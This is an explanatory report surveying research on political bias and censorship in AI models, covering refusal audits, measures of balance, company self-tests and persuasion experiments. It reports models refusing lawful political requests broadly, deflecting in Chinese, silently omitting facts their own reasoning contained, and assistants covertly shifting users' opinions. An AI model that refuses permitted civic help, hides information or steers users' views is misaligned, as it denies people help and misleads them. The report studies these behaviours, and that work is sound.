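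The Board worries that models spread restrictive laws to places where they don't apply. Some refusals mentioned those laws, such as Thailand's ban on insulting the king, but the results don't follow the law closely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every flyer about President Erdogan, although Turkey enforces its law against criticizing him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which protects free speech, but only 7.5% of those about the other permissive countries. A general wariness of sensitive subjects, including anything connected with China, would fit these exceptions better than knowledge of each country's laws.

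The researchers sent their requests from an Australian internet address to represent a user whom the restrictive laws don't cover, but the models probably saw only the text of each request. The flyer prompt placed the protest in the restrictive country, so a model could reasonably have inferred that the user was in Thailand, for example, and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. The limerick is a fairer test because it involves no protest, and refusal rates for it were generally lower. To test the Board's own example of a demonstration in Brisbane against China's government, the prompt would have to mention Brisbane.

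Models' answers to another set of yes-or-no questions also suggest concern about danger. The Board asked whether to support each government and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. Models were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments than permissive ones, but also less likely to endorse protests against them. Of the answers that advised against protest in restrictive countries, 57% included reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, and often cited human rights, but it also advised against protesting in all five countries. A model that had simply absorbed those governments' propaganda would be unlikely to answer both questions that way.

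*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested models on material that was already controversial or censored, and found that the country involved had no effect on the pattern of refusals. The Board did find a difference between countries, which may be because it used ordinary requests and newer models.

The Board could not determine the cause. For the Fortune report *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked the American companies about these findings. Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

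### Refusals and omissions in models built in China

Developers in China face a legal command, so outside audits of their models should show how such a command affects answers. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and web pages the government had blocked. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time.

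Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. Pan and Xu also counted answers that lacked the key facts, which made up about 22% of DeepSeek's answers and 6% to 10% of those from the foreign models they scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship by praising lawful management of the internet, without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites. Some such incomplete answers may be ordinary mistakes, since BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave no more of them than the foreign models did.

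*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning on 646 sensitive topics with its final answers. Outright blocks were rare, but the answers omitted material that had appeared in the reasoning, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation for the omissions. Someone who read only the answer could not tell that anything had been left out.

Models from different countries also differ in size, training data and purpose, so comparisons between them are hard to interpret. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, largely avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0%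 of otherwise identical requests about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about invented places. Kimi K2.6, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. The gap is much smaller than in the Chinese models, but it supports the Oversight Board's finding and comes from a better-controlled test.

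The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even when the aim was to organise people in support of the government, they refused 53.7% of requests. Earlier research found that China's social media censors similarly focused on organising, removing posts that could bring crowds together but often tolerating complaints. The models were stricter about complaints, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. In a separate test, most of the models could reliably distinguish criticism from mobilisation, so confusion between the two does not explain why the refusals were so broad.

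When the models avoided helping with requests in English, they usually refused openly. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers were deflections, such as heavily qualified advice or a referral to the authorities, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counts only open refusals would therefore overstate how helpful these models are to Chinese speakers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar shift in models that interpret images.

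### Which audits can tell the routes apart

A model's refusal to criticise Xi looks the same whether an official demanded it or a nervous employee thought it wise. To find the cause, researchers have to hold some of the possible causes constant, which they can do with several comparisons. Some of these comparisons require access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which the developers of open models publish.

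| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Same model and question, two languages | Influence from the training text in each language |
| Same model before and after post-training | Something the developer did after pretraining |
| Same weights in the company's app and on another computer | Filters in the company's app |
| Same model and request, two countries | Sensitivity to one country, by any of the routes |
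| Similar models before and after a law | Legal command |

Pan and Xu compared responses in Chinese and English to test whether training text could explain the refusals in Chinese models. The models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't refusing simply because they were less capable. Training text probably contributes to the refusals, but it can't account for most of them.

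The language test can miss a slant that a model shows in both languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a fairly small gap between languages because its English answers already describe China's system as "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models in the same language, and V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both. This comparison does not show what caused the slant.

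Comparing a model before and after post-training is more direct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) did this for Qwen2.5 and found that politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group. They did not stand out in Llama 2, so turning a text predictor into an assistant does not normally cause this change. It probably comes from Qwen2.5's post-training, though the comparison can't establish that anyone at Alibaba intended it.

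DeepSeek's R1 model seems to have two layers of censorship. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, but the model also refuses questions and gives party-line answers when run without the app. *R1dacted* (2025) found that V3, which DeepSeek built on the same pretrained base, censored about 13% of 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training. But the researchers had chosen the questions because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would have censored fewer of them.

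These tests can distinguish the effects of training text from the effects of what developers do afterwards, but not whether developers acted because the law required it or because they were cautious. In China the two reasons overlap, because companies comply with the law by guessing cautiously at what it requires. Comparing models from before and after a law took effect could help separate them. In Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM was the only Chinese model that predated the rules of August 2023, and it refused far less than the others. But one model is too few to support a conclusion, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference.

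Documents are better evidence than a model's answers that a government ordered the model's behavior. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, reports that 611 generative AI services had completed China's mandatory registration by November 2025. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. For American models, the most useful document would be a list of changes that a company made to satisfy foreign governments. The 2025 procurement memorandum allows US agencies, but not the public, to request such a list from vendors.

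Without such documents, the evidence on American models suggests that different behaviours have different causes. Training text is the most likely source of the more favourable answers in Chinese, since these appear in models from different companies and became more favourable when researchers added state news to a small model's training. Caution better explains the refusals to write flyers, which vary greatly between models from the same company and often come with warnings about danger. Researchers could test this on Llama 4 Maverick, because Meta has published its weights from before and after post-training. If only the later version were warier of Xi than of Trump, web text alone would not explain the refusals.

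## Measuring political balance in model answers

Refusals are fairly easy to count, but to measure political balance, researchers first have to decide what a balanced answer is. Some look for arguments from both sides, and others ask readers whether they can tell which way the answer leans. Still others check whether the two sides approve of it equally, or count how many of the public's views it covers. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

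### Classifying the arguments in an answer

In June 2026 the Washington Post put a set of political questions to six models, using questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes the method. The instructions limited each answer to 30 words and told the model not to write in the first person. A reporter then marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that were purely left-leaning:

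| Model | Answers with only left-leaning positions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. When asked about raising taxes on the wealthy, it endorsed the idea, although OpenAI's Model Spec uses almost the same question as an example of when to give arguments on both sides. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, but Arya argued for the left 12 times as often as for the right, which suggests that it is hard to give a model a deliberate slant.

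Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, including when the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest in response to that question. The Post's method counts Gemini's answer as balanced, but anyone who considers it settled that such wars are wrong would call it false balance. The method can't distinguish balance from false balance because it counts the sides an answer presents, regardless of whether the question has two defensible sides.

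The Post asked every question five times and had both a reporter and an AI model classify the answers. The two classifications matched 98% of the time and the proportions stayed about the same, so careless classification or an unlucky run probably doesn't explain the results. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that people rarely use Claude this way and that it normally has room for more context. That is true, but Gemini fitted two sides into 30 words almost every time. The wording of the instructions may have mattered more than the word limit, because the instruction not to give "the essay" a title may have led models to argue for a thesis.

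*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) gave models much more space to answer. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 107 policy proposals, most of them from online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties, and combined each one with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a tweet or a press release. Each task came in three forms. One simply named the proposal, and the other two asked for text on why it was a good idea or why it was a bad idea. That made 148,302 requests, all in Swedish.

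An AI classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into six groups: entirely for the proposal, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, entirely against, and refusals. The table shows how many of the 107 proposals produced a majority of neutral or entirely supportive texts when the request took no side:

| Model | Mostly neutral texts | Mostly texts entirely in favour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
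| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most neutral in this one, about two months later.

The list included both a wealth tax and lower taxes, so supporting a proposal could mean leaning either left or right. To find each model's political direction, Bruinsma and colleagues scored its position on each proposal from −2 (against) to +2 (for). Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others +0.79. Grok took the more conservative position on both proposals and on several others about migration and crime.

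On average, however, the other five models supported both a third legal gender and repealing the existing reform, though few people would support both. Much of that support probably comes from the task, since a model asked for a manifesto about a proposal will tend to write one in favour of it. This would also help explain why no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the choice and wording of the proposals could have the same effect.

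The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the researchers summarized this by saying that models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. The scoring may partly explain this result, because it gave every party a 1 or 2 for or against each proposal, and never zero. A model that was neutral on everything would therefore be closest to whichever party most often chose the milder option, even if it agreed with that party on none of the proposals.

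The paper came out before people had finished checking a sample of the classifier's labels. Such checks matter because models can misjudge political leaning. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning and correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. The Swedish classifier's task was easier because it only had to decide whether a text was for or against a named proposal.

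Studies also disagree about Grok. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on an audit by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. Among the answers Forum AI judged biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and those from Grok mostly leaned right, whereas in the Post's test Grok leaned left more often than right. The two audits used different questions, and Forum AI's finding covers only the answers it judged biased. Forum AI also found that 90% of answers about elections failed, but that figure is a weak measure of balance because it combines bias with factual errors and poor choice of sources.

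Other researchers give models political quizzes. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a team that had models take positions on statements from the questionnaires Danish candidates fill in before elections. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a similar test of seven chatbots, in which the safeguards against taking political positions were easy to get around in all but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. A quiz shows which position a model takes when pressed for an answer, but it is a poor test of balance because a model that would normally present both sides isn't allowed to.

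### Asking readers which way an answer leans

The questions in the Post's test came from a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models and asked about each answer's partisan slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements about 24 models on 30 topics.

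*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' agreement is the most persuasive part of the result, since they had no obvious reason to complain. Readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with about four times the perceived slant of Google's. Models from Musk's xAI came second, also leaning left. On average, readers could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral.

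For example, a model from Alibaba answered a question about the death penalty by saying that abolishing it "promotes fairness". It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality. With this instruction, one of Google's models gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

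This method doesn't rely on a reporter's or an AI's idea of what counts as left-wing, and it measures whether customers think a product is biased, which companies care about. But Hall acknowledges that readers may find a factually wrong answer neutral and a correct one slanted. Readers are also unlikely to notice when an answer omits an argument they have never heard. For example, an answer about the voting age that ignored the option of 17 would probably seem neutral to almost everyone.

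### Equal approval from both sides

A refusal may have no visible slant and still satisfy nobody. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that people on each side should approve of an answer as much as possible and about equally. They call the answer that meets both conditions the point of maximum equal approval.

Suppose people who support and oppose votes at 16 rate four answers, with these invented results:

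| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for 16 only | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Case for 18 only | 30% | 78% | 48 points |
| Both cases | 68% | 66% | 2 points |
| Refusal | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The first step is to discard any answer that another one beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The refusal goes, because both groups prefer the answer with both cases. The other three stay, since replacing any of them would cost approval on at least one side. Economists call such a set the Pareto frontier. The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap, which is the one giving both cases. In symbols, the neutral answer to question $x$ is

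$$y^*_x = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the frontier and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval of answer $y$. Without the first step the refusal would have won, because its gap is zero.

Stray and colleagues tested this on 20 disputed American issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took questions from Reddit posts and lightly edited them. Some questions were neutral and others were loaded towards one side. Each had eight answers. Five were ordinary answers from different companies' models, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing its source. The researchers released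 the results as a dataset called PARETO.

The scores below show participants' average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" across all 20 issues, not the percentage of people who agreed. They run from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
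| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The most controlled comparison is between GPT-5.4's default and balanced answers, because the same model wrote both. Balancing the answers raised conservatives' approval by 0.08 and lowered liberals' by 0.03. The balanced answer was the point of maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other answer was on more than 15%. Grok's default answers had an equally small gap between liberals' and conservatives' approval, but they reached the frontier on only one issue in 20, because some other answer nearly always pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

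The averages hide differences between issues. Several models' default answers pleased conservatives more than liberals on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Grok leaned towards liberals on abortion and towards conservatives on deportation. A model can also get a small average gap by leaning left on half the issues and right on the other half, but someone who asks about only one of them would still get a slanted answer. All the models did worse on emotionally or politically loaded questions, so an audit that uses only neutral wording will probably overstate how well they do in use.

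People can approve of an answer that is false, which is partly why Stray and colleagues chose questions about values. They also expect readers to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. It seems plausible for falsehoods that one side recognises. However, the measure doesn't penalise a model for repeating a falsehood that both sides believe.

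Equal approval also gives a small side as much weight as a large one, so if 90% of people held one view and 10% the other, each group's average would count the same. Stray and colleagues see this as protection for minorities, who often have less power, but the rule would equally protect a small group with a poor case. They acknowledge the criticism that treating unequal groups equally can preserve the inequality, but reply that people often disagree about which side has more power.

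Someone also has to decide which sides to include. The researchers used two per issue. For future work, they suggest that if an answer has room for $k$ positions, it should represent any group with similar views that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population. With room for four positions, a view held by a quarter of people would be guaranteed a place. Supporters of a voting age of 17 would probably have no such guarantee, even if their arguments were good, because the rule depends only on a group's size.

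### Counting the views an answer covers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues start from Overton pluralism, which asks an answer to include every reasonable view. Their measure, the OvertonScore, is the share of those views that an answer represents, averaged over many questions. For one question $x$ and model $M$,

$$\text{coverage}(M,x) = \frac{\text{number of views in } W(x) \text{ that the answer represents}}{\text{number of views in } W(x)},$$

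where $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable views.

The researchers found the views by asking people. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three questions, voted on whether they agreed with other participants' opinions, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. A program then grouped people who had voted alike. An answer counted as covering a group's view if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4.

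This produced six groups on whether the government should tighten gun control or protect gun rights. Suppose an answer represents only the 61% who want stricter laws to reduce violence and the 5% who want some regulation but also affirm gun rights. It covers two of the six views, so it scores 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a version that weights each view by its popularity, which gives the same answer a score of about 0.66. The unweighted score counts a view held by one person in twenty as much as a majority opinion. Weighting avoids this, but it lets a model score well by representing only the majority.

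The published study covers 1,208 Americans, 60 questions and eight models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report scores of only 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. Some models covered views that others missed, so counting a view as covered if any of the eight represented it would raise the score to 0.687. Someone who read all eight answers would therefore find many more views than someone who read one, which supports the case for variety across models, but nearly a third of the views would still be missing.

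DeepSeek V3 scored highest across all 60 questions but lowest, at 0.22, on the 15 political questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The other 45 covered subjects such as religion, family and work. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on the political questions, at 0.36, although readers in the earlier study had judged OpenAI's models the most slanted. Those readers rated a different group of OpenAI models, so the results don't strictly conflict.

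The scores are low partly because the threshold is strict. A group that gives an answer an average of 3.9 counts as entirely unrepresented, and people may give a low rating because an answer states their view less forcefully than they would. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried other thresholds and found that the models' ranking stayed stable. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that models omit about 60% of reasonable views.

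Stray and colleagues criticise the measure for ignoring the drawbacks of adding views. Coverage can only rise as an answer gets longer, even if the reader stops reading halfway or one group objects to seeing another's opinion.

Because surveys are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether an AI could predict people's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions ranked the models much as people had, with a correlation of 0.88, but Gemini badly overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the political questions. Using its predictions for Claude would have moved that model from seventh place to second. An AI grader like this could help a developer track its progress between surveys, but it isn't accurate enough to determine which company's model is fairer.

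### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

Both companies rely on AI graders. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

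- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models, which were already low (0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3). Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias.

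That last figure counts every response, including help with spreadsheets and recipes, so it could be low even if many political answers were biased. If one response in a thousand were about politics and a tenth of those were biased, the total would still be only 0.01%. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. A rate for political questions alone would be much more useful.

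Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending Republican policy. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally helpful and detailed. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Over 1,350 pairs, the scores for even-handedness were as follows:

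| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, which raises a suspicion of favouritism, though it ranked two competitors above itself. A more serious problem is that Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt that tells it to be balanced, but tested GPT-5 with no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so the gap between GPT-5 and Claude may not exist in the products people use.

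Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. Two models that agree may both be wrong, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. Models can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but never did what the user had asked.

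A model can pass Anthropic's main test without mentioning opposing views, provided it argues equally well for whichever side the user requests. Even Claude Opus 4.1, which acknowledged the other side more often than any other model, did so in only 46% of its answers. Fairness in arguing for either side is now common. In the Swedish study, each model argued against a proposal in 97% to 99% of texts when asked to oppose it, and in favour in 83% to 93% when asked to support it. This fairness matters most to people who already know which side they want. Someone who asks an open question gets the default answer, where both the Post and Stray and colleagues found a lean.

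### Why the results differ

Even with identical answers, the measures would reach different verdicts. These are the likely results for four answers to the question about the voting age:

| Answer | Classifying arguments | Perceived slant | Equal approval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No position | Little | Even but low | None |
| Case for 16 only | One-sided | Clear | High on one side | One view |
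| Cases for 16 and 18 | Balanced | Little | Even and high | Two views |
| Cases for 14, 16, 17, 18 and a referendum | Balanced | Little | Lower if readers find it too long | All five |

A company can choose a measure that suits its product. Gemini usually gives two sides, so it does very well when a reporter counts sides, but it would do less well on a question where opinion falls into six groups. Anthropic says that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

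The Post and the Swedish team both classified what the text argued but reached opposite conclusions about OpenAI, so the definition doesn't fully explain the difference. The Post asked in English whether the United States should adopt some policy and limited answers to 30 words. The Swedish team asked for essays, speeches and posts about a named proposal and allowed several hundred words, which leaves room for objections. The Post and the Swedish team also tested different versions of OpenAI's model. Without a study that changes one of these things at a time, nobody can say which mattered most. A simple first test would put the Post's questions to one model with limits of 30, 100 and 500 words.

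The results agree more on American questions. Readers in 2025, the Post in 2026 and the participants in PARETO all found that OpenAI's default answers leaned left, and more so than Google's. OpenAI's finding of very little bias in GPT-5 contradicts them less than it seems to, because each answer's final score reflected all five faults. Two of these, refusing and dismissing the user, were rare, and an answer can avoid both while still leaving out one side of the argument.

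### What users say they want

Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even over answers that matched their own party. In PARETO, however, participants' approval was highest for answers that argued their own side of the issue, at about 0.75, and slightly lower for balanced ones, at just under 0.70. Both findings could be right, because party is a rough guide to what someone thinks about a particular issue. Many participants in PARETO held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. A Republican who opposes the death penalty, for example, may not like an answer on that issue written for Republicans.

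On average, participants approved of balanced answers slightly less than answers arguing their own side, but the gap was large on some issues. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer on abortion, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on moving money from the police to social services. Some of these readers objected to seeing the other side at all. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Others wanted a verdict, including a participant who praised Grok for stating its answer on gun control immediately. Still, participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. They also rated balanced answers about as fair as answers for their own side.

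These preferences come from people whom researchers paid to read AI answers about politics, which most Americans do not seek out. In a March 2026 survey by the Polarization Research Lab, few respondents said they used AI directly to understand politics, though nearly half used it at least occasionally for news. Westwood says neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral.

A high rating for one balanced answer also doesn't show which assistant someone would keep using for a year. A company could let users choose a model that matches their politics, and Hall thinks this would lower the stakes because no company would dictate values to everyone. He also asks whether it is good for people if the AI they choose "only tells you things you already believe".

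## Experiments with assistants that favour one side

A model's slant matters more if it changes what its users think. Audits examine only the model's answers, so they can't show whether this happens. Researchers test it by randomly assigning people to assistants with different slants and then asking for their opinions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' opinions is probably due to the slant.

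### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment with autocomplete, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They paid 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one of these groups, the researchers had secretly prompted the model to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

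Independent judges then labelled each sentence. People who used an assistant, whether favourable to social media or critical of it, were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Their opinions shifted too, though less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

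People who wrote alone had no assistant at all, so comparing them with the others can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having an assistant. But the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, which only the slant can explain. The effect on the essays was about twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes, so haste accounts for some of it. Even so, the slower group also wrote more of what the model favoured.

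*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read the model's arguments as a list before writing without help. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. They also moved opinions more than the list did, so exposure to new arguments can't fully explain the shift.

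In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance, which Jakesch and colleagues had not done. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the slanted assistant, now running on GPT-4, moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not.

Most users in both studies failed to notice the slant. Although 86% of the full sentences suggested by the assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' study argued for one side, only 10% of participants noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it opposed their view.

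Dolan also reports that opinions shifted among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggestions. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Reactive Writers*. They replayed writing sessions to 19 participants, asking what they had been thinking, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often saw a suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas, and then focused on judging and extending the model's. Topics the model raised tended to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could delete anything, but someone who rejected a suggested sentence about cyberbullying, for example, might still write a paragraph about it.

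### Models that lean without arguing a case

A slanted model can influence people without writing their text or trying to win an argument. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), researchers gave models a liberal leaning, a conservative leaning or neither. People used them to form opinions on policies and to divide a budget among four areas of government. For the budget, each participant drafted a plan, asked the model for feedback and then submitted a final version. According to the summary by Wise, Zhou and colleagues in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), participants' opinions and budgets moved towards the model's leaning, even when they belonged to the opposing party, and recognising the bias gave little protection.

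Wise and colleagues then tested whether emphasis alone can shift people's views. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots, all of which gave the same accurate facts. One was neutral, one framed the facts to favour an increase, and one framed them to favour cuts, for instance by pointing to schools and healthcare. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the other two shifted their views towards the side their chatbot favoured. If this result holds up, a model could state every relevant fact correctly and still push its users towards one side.

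Some people moved the other way. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase. The study is small, and 178 of the 514 people it recruited didn't finish. If people were more likely to leave when they disliked their chatbot, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

Both studies used deliberately slanted assistants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites evidence that everyday conversations with general-purpose chatbots can also shift political views. One such conversation probably has a smaller effect than those in the experiments, because default answers tend to be milder than deliberately slanted ones. In PARETO, for example, GPT-5.4's default answers divided liberals and conservatives less than half as much as the answers it wrote for one side.

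### Conversations with a model told to persuade

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured how far 19 models could shift the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model that was meant to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

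The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations were more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

Many people had expected persuasion to come from huge models or from arguments tailored to each user. Both mattered less than the model's instructions and its post-training:

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in pretraining added about 1.6 points.
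- **Personal information.** Giving the model details about the user, such as age, politics or reasons for an opinion, added 0.4 points on average.
- **Instructions.** Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the user's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.
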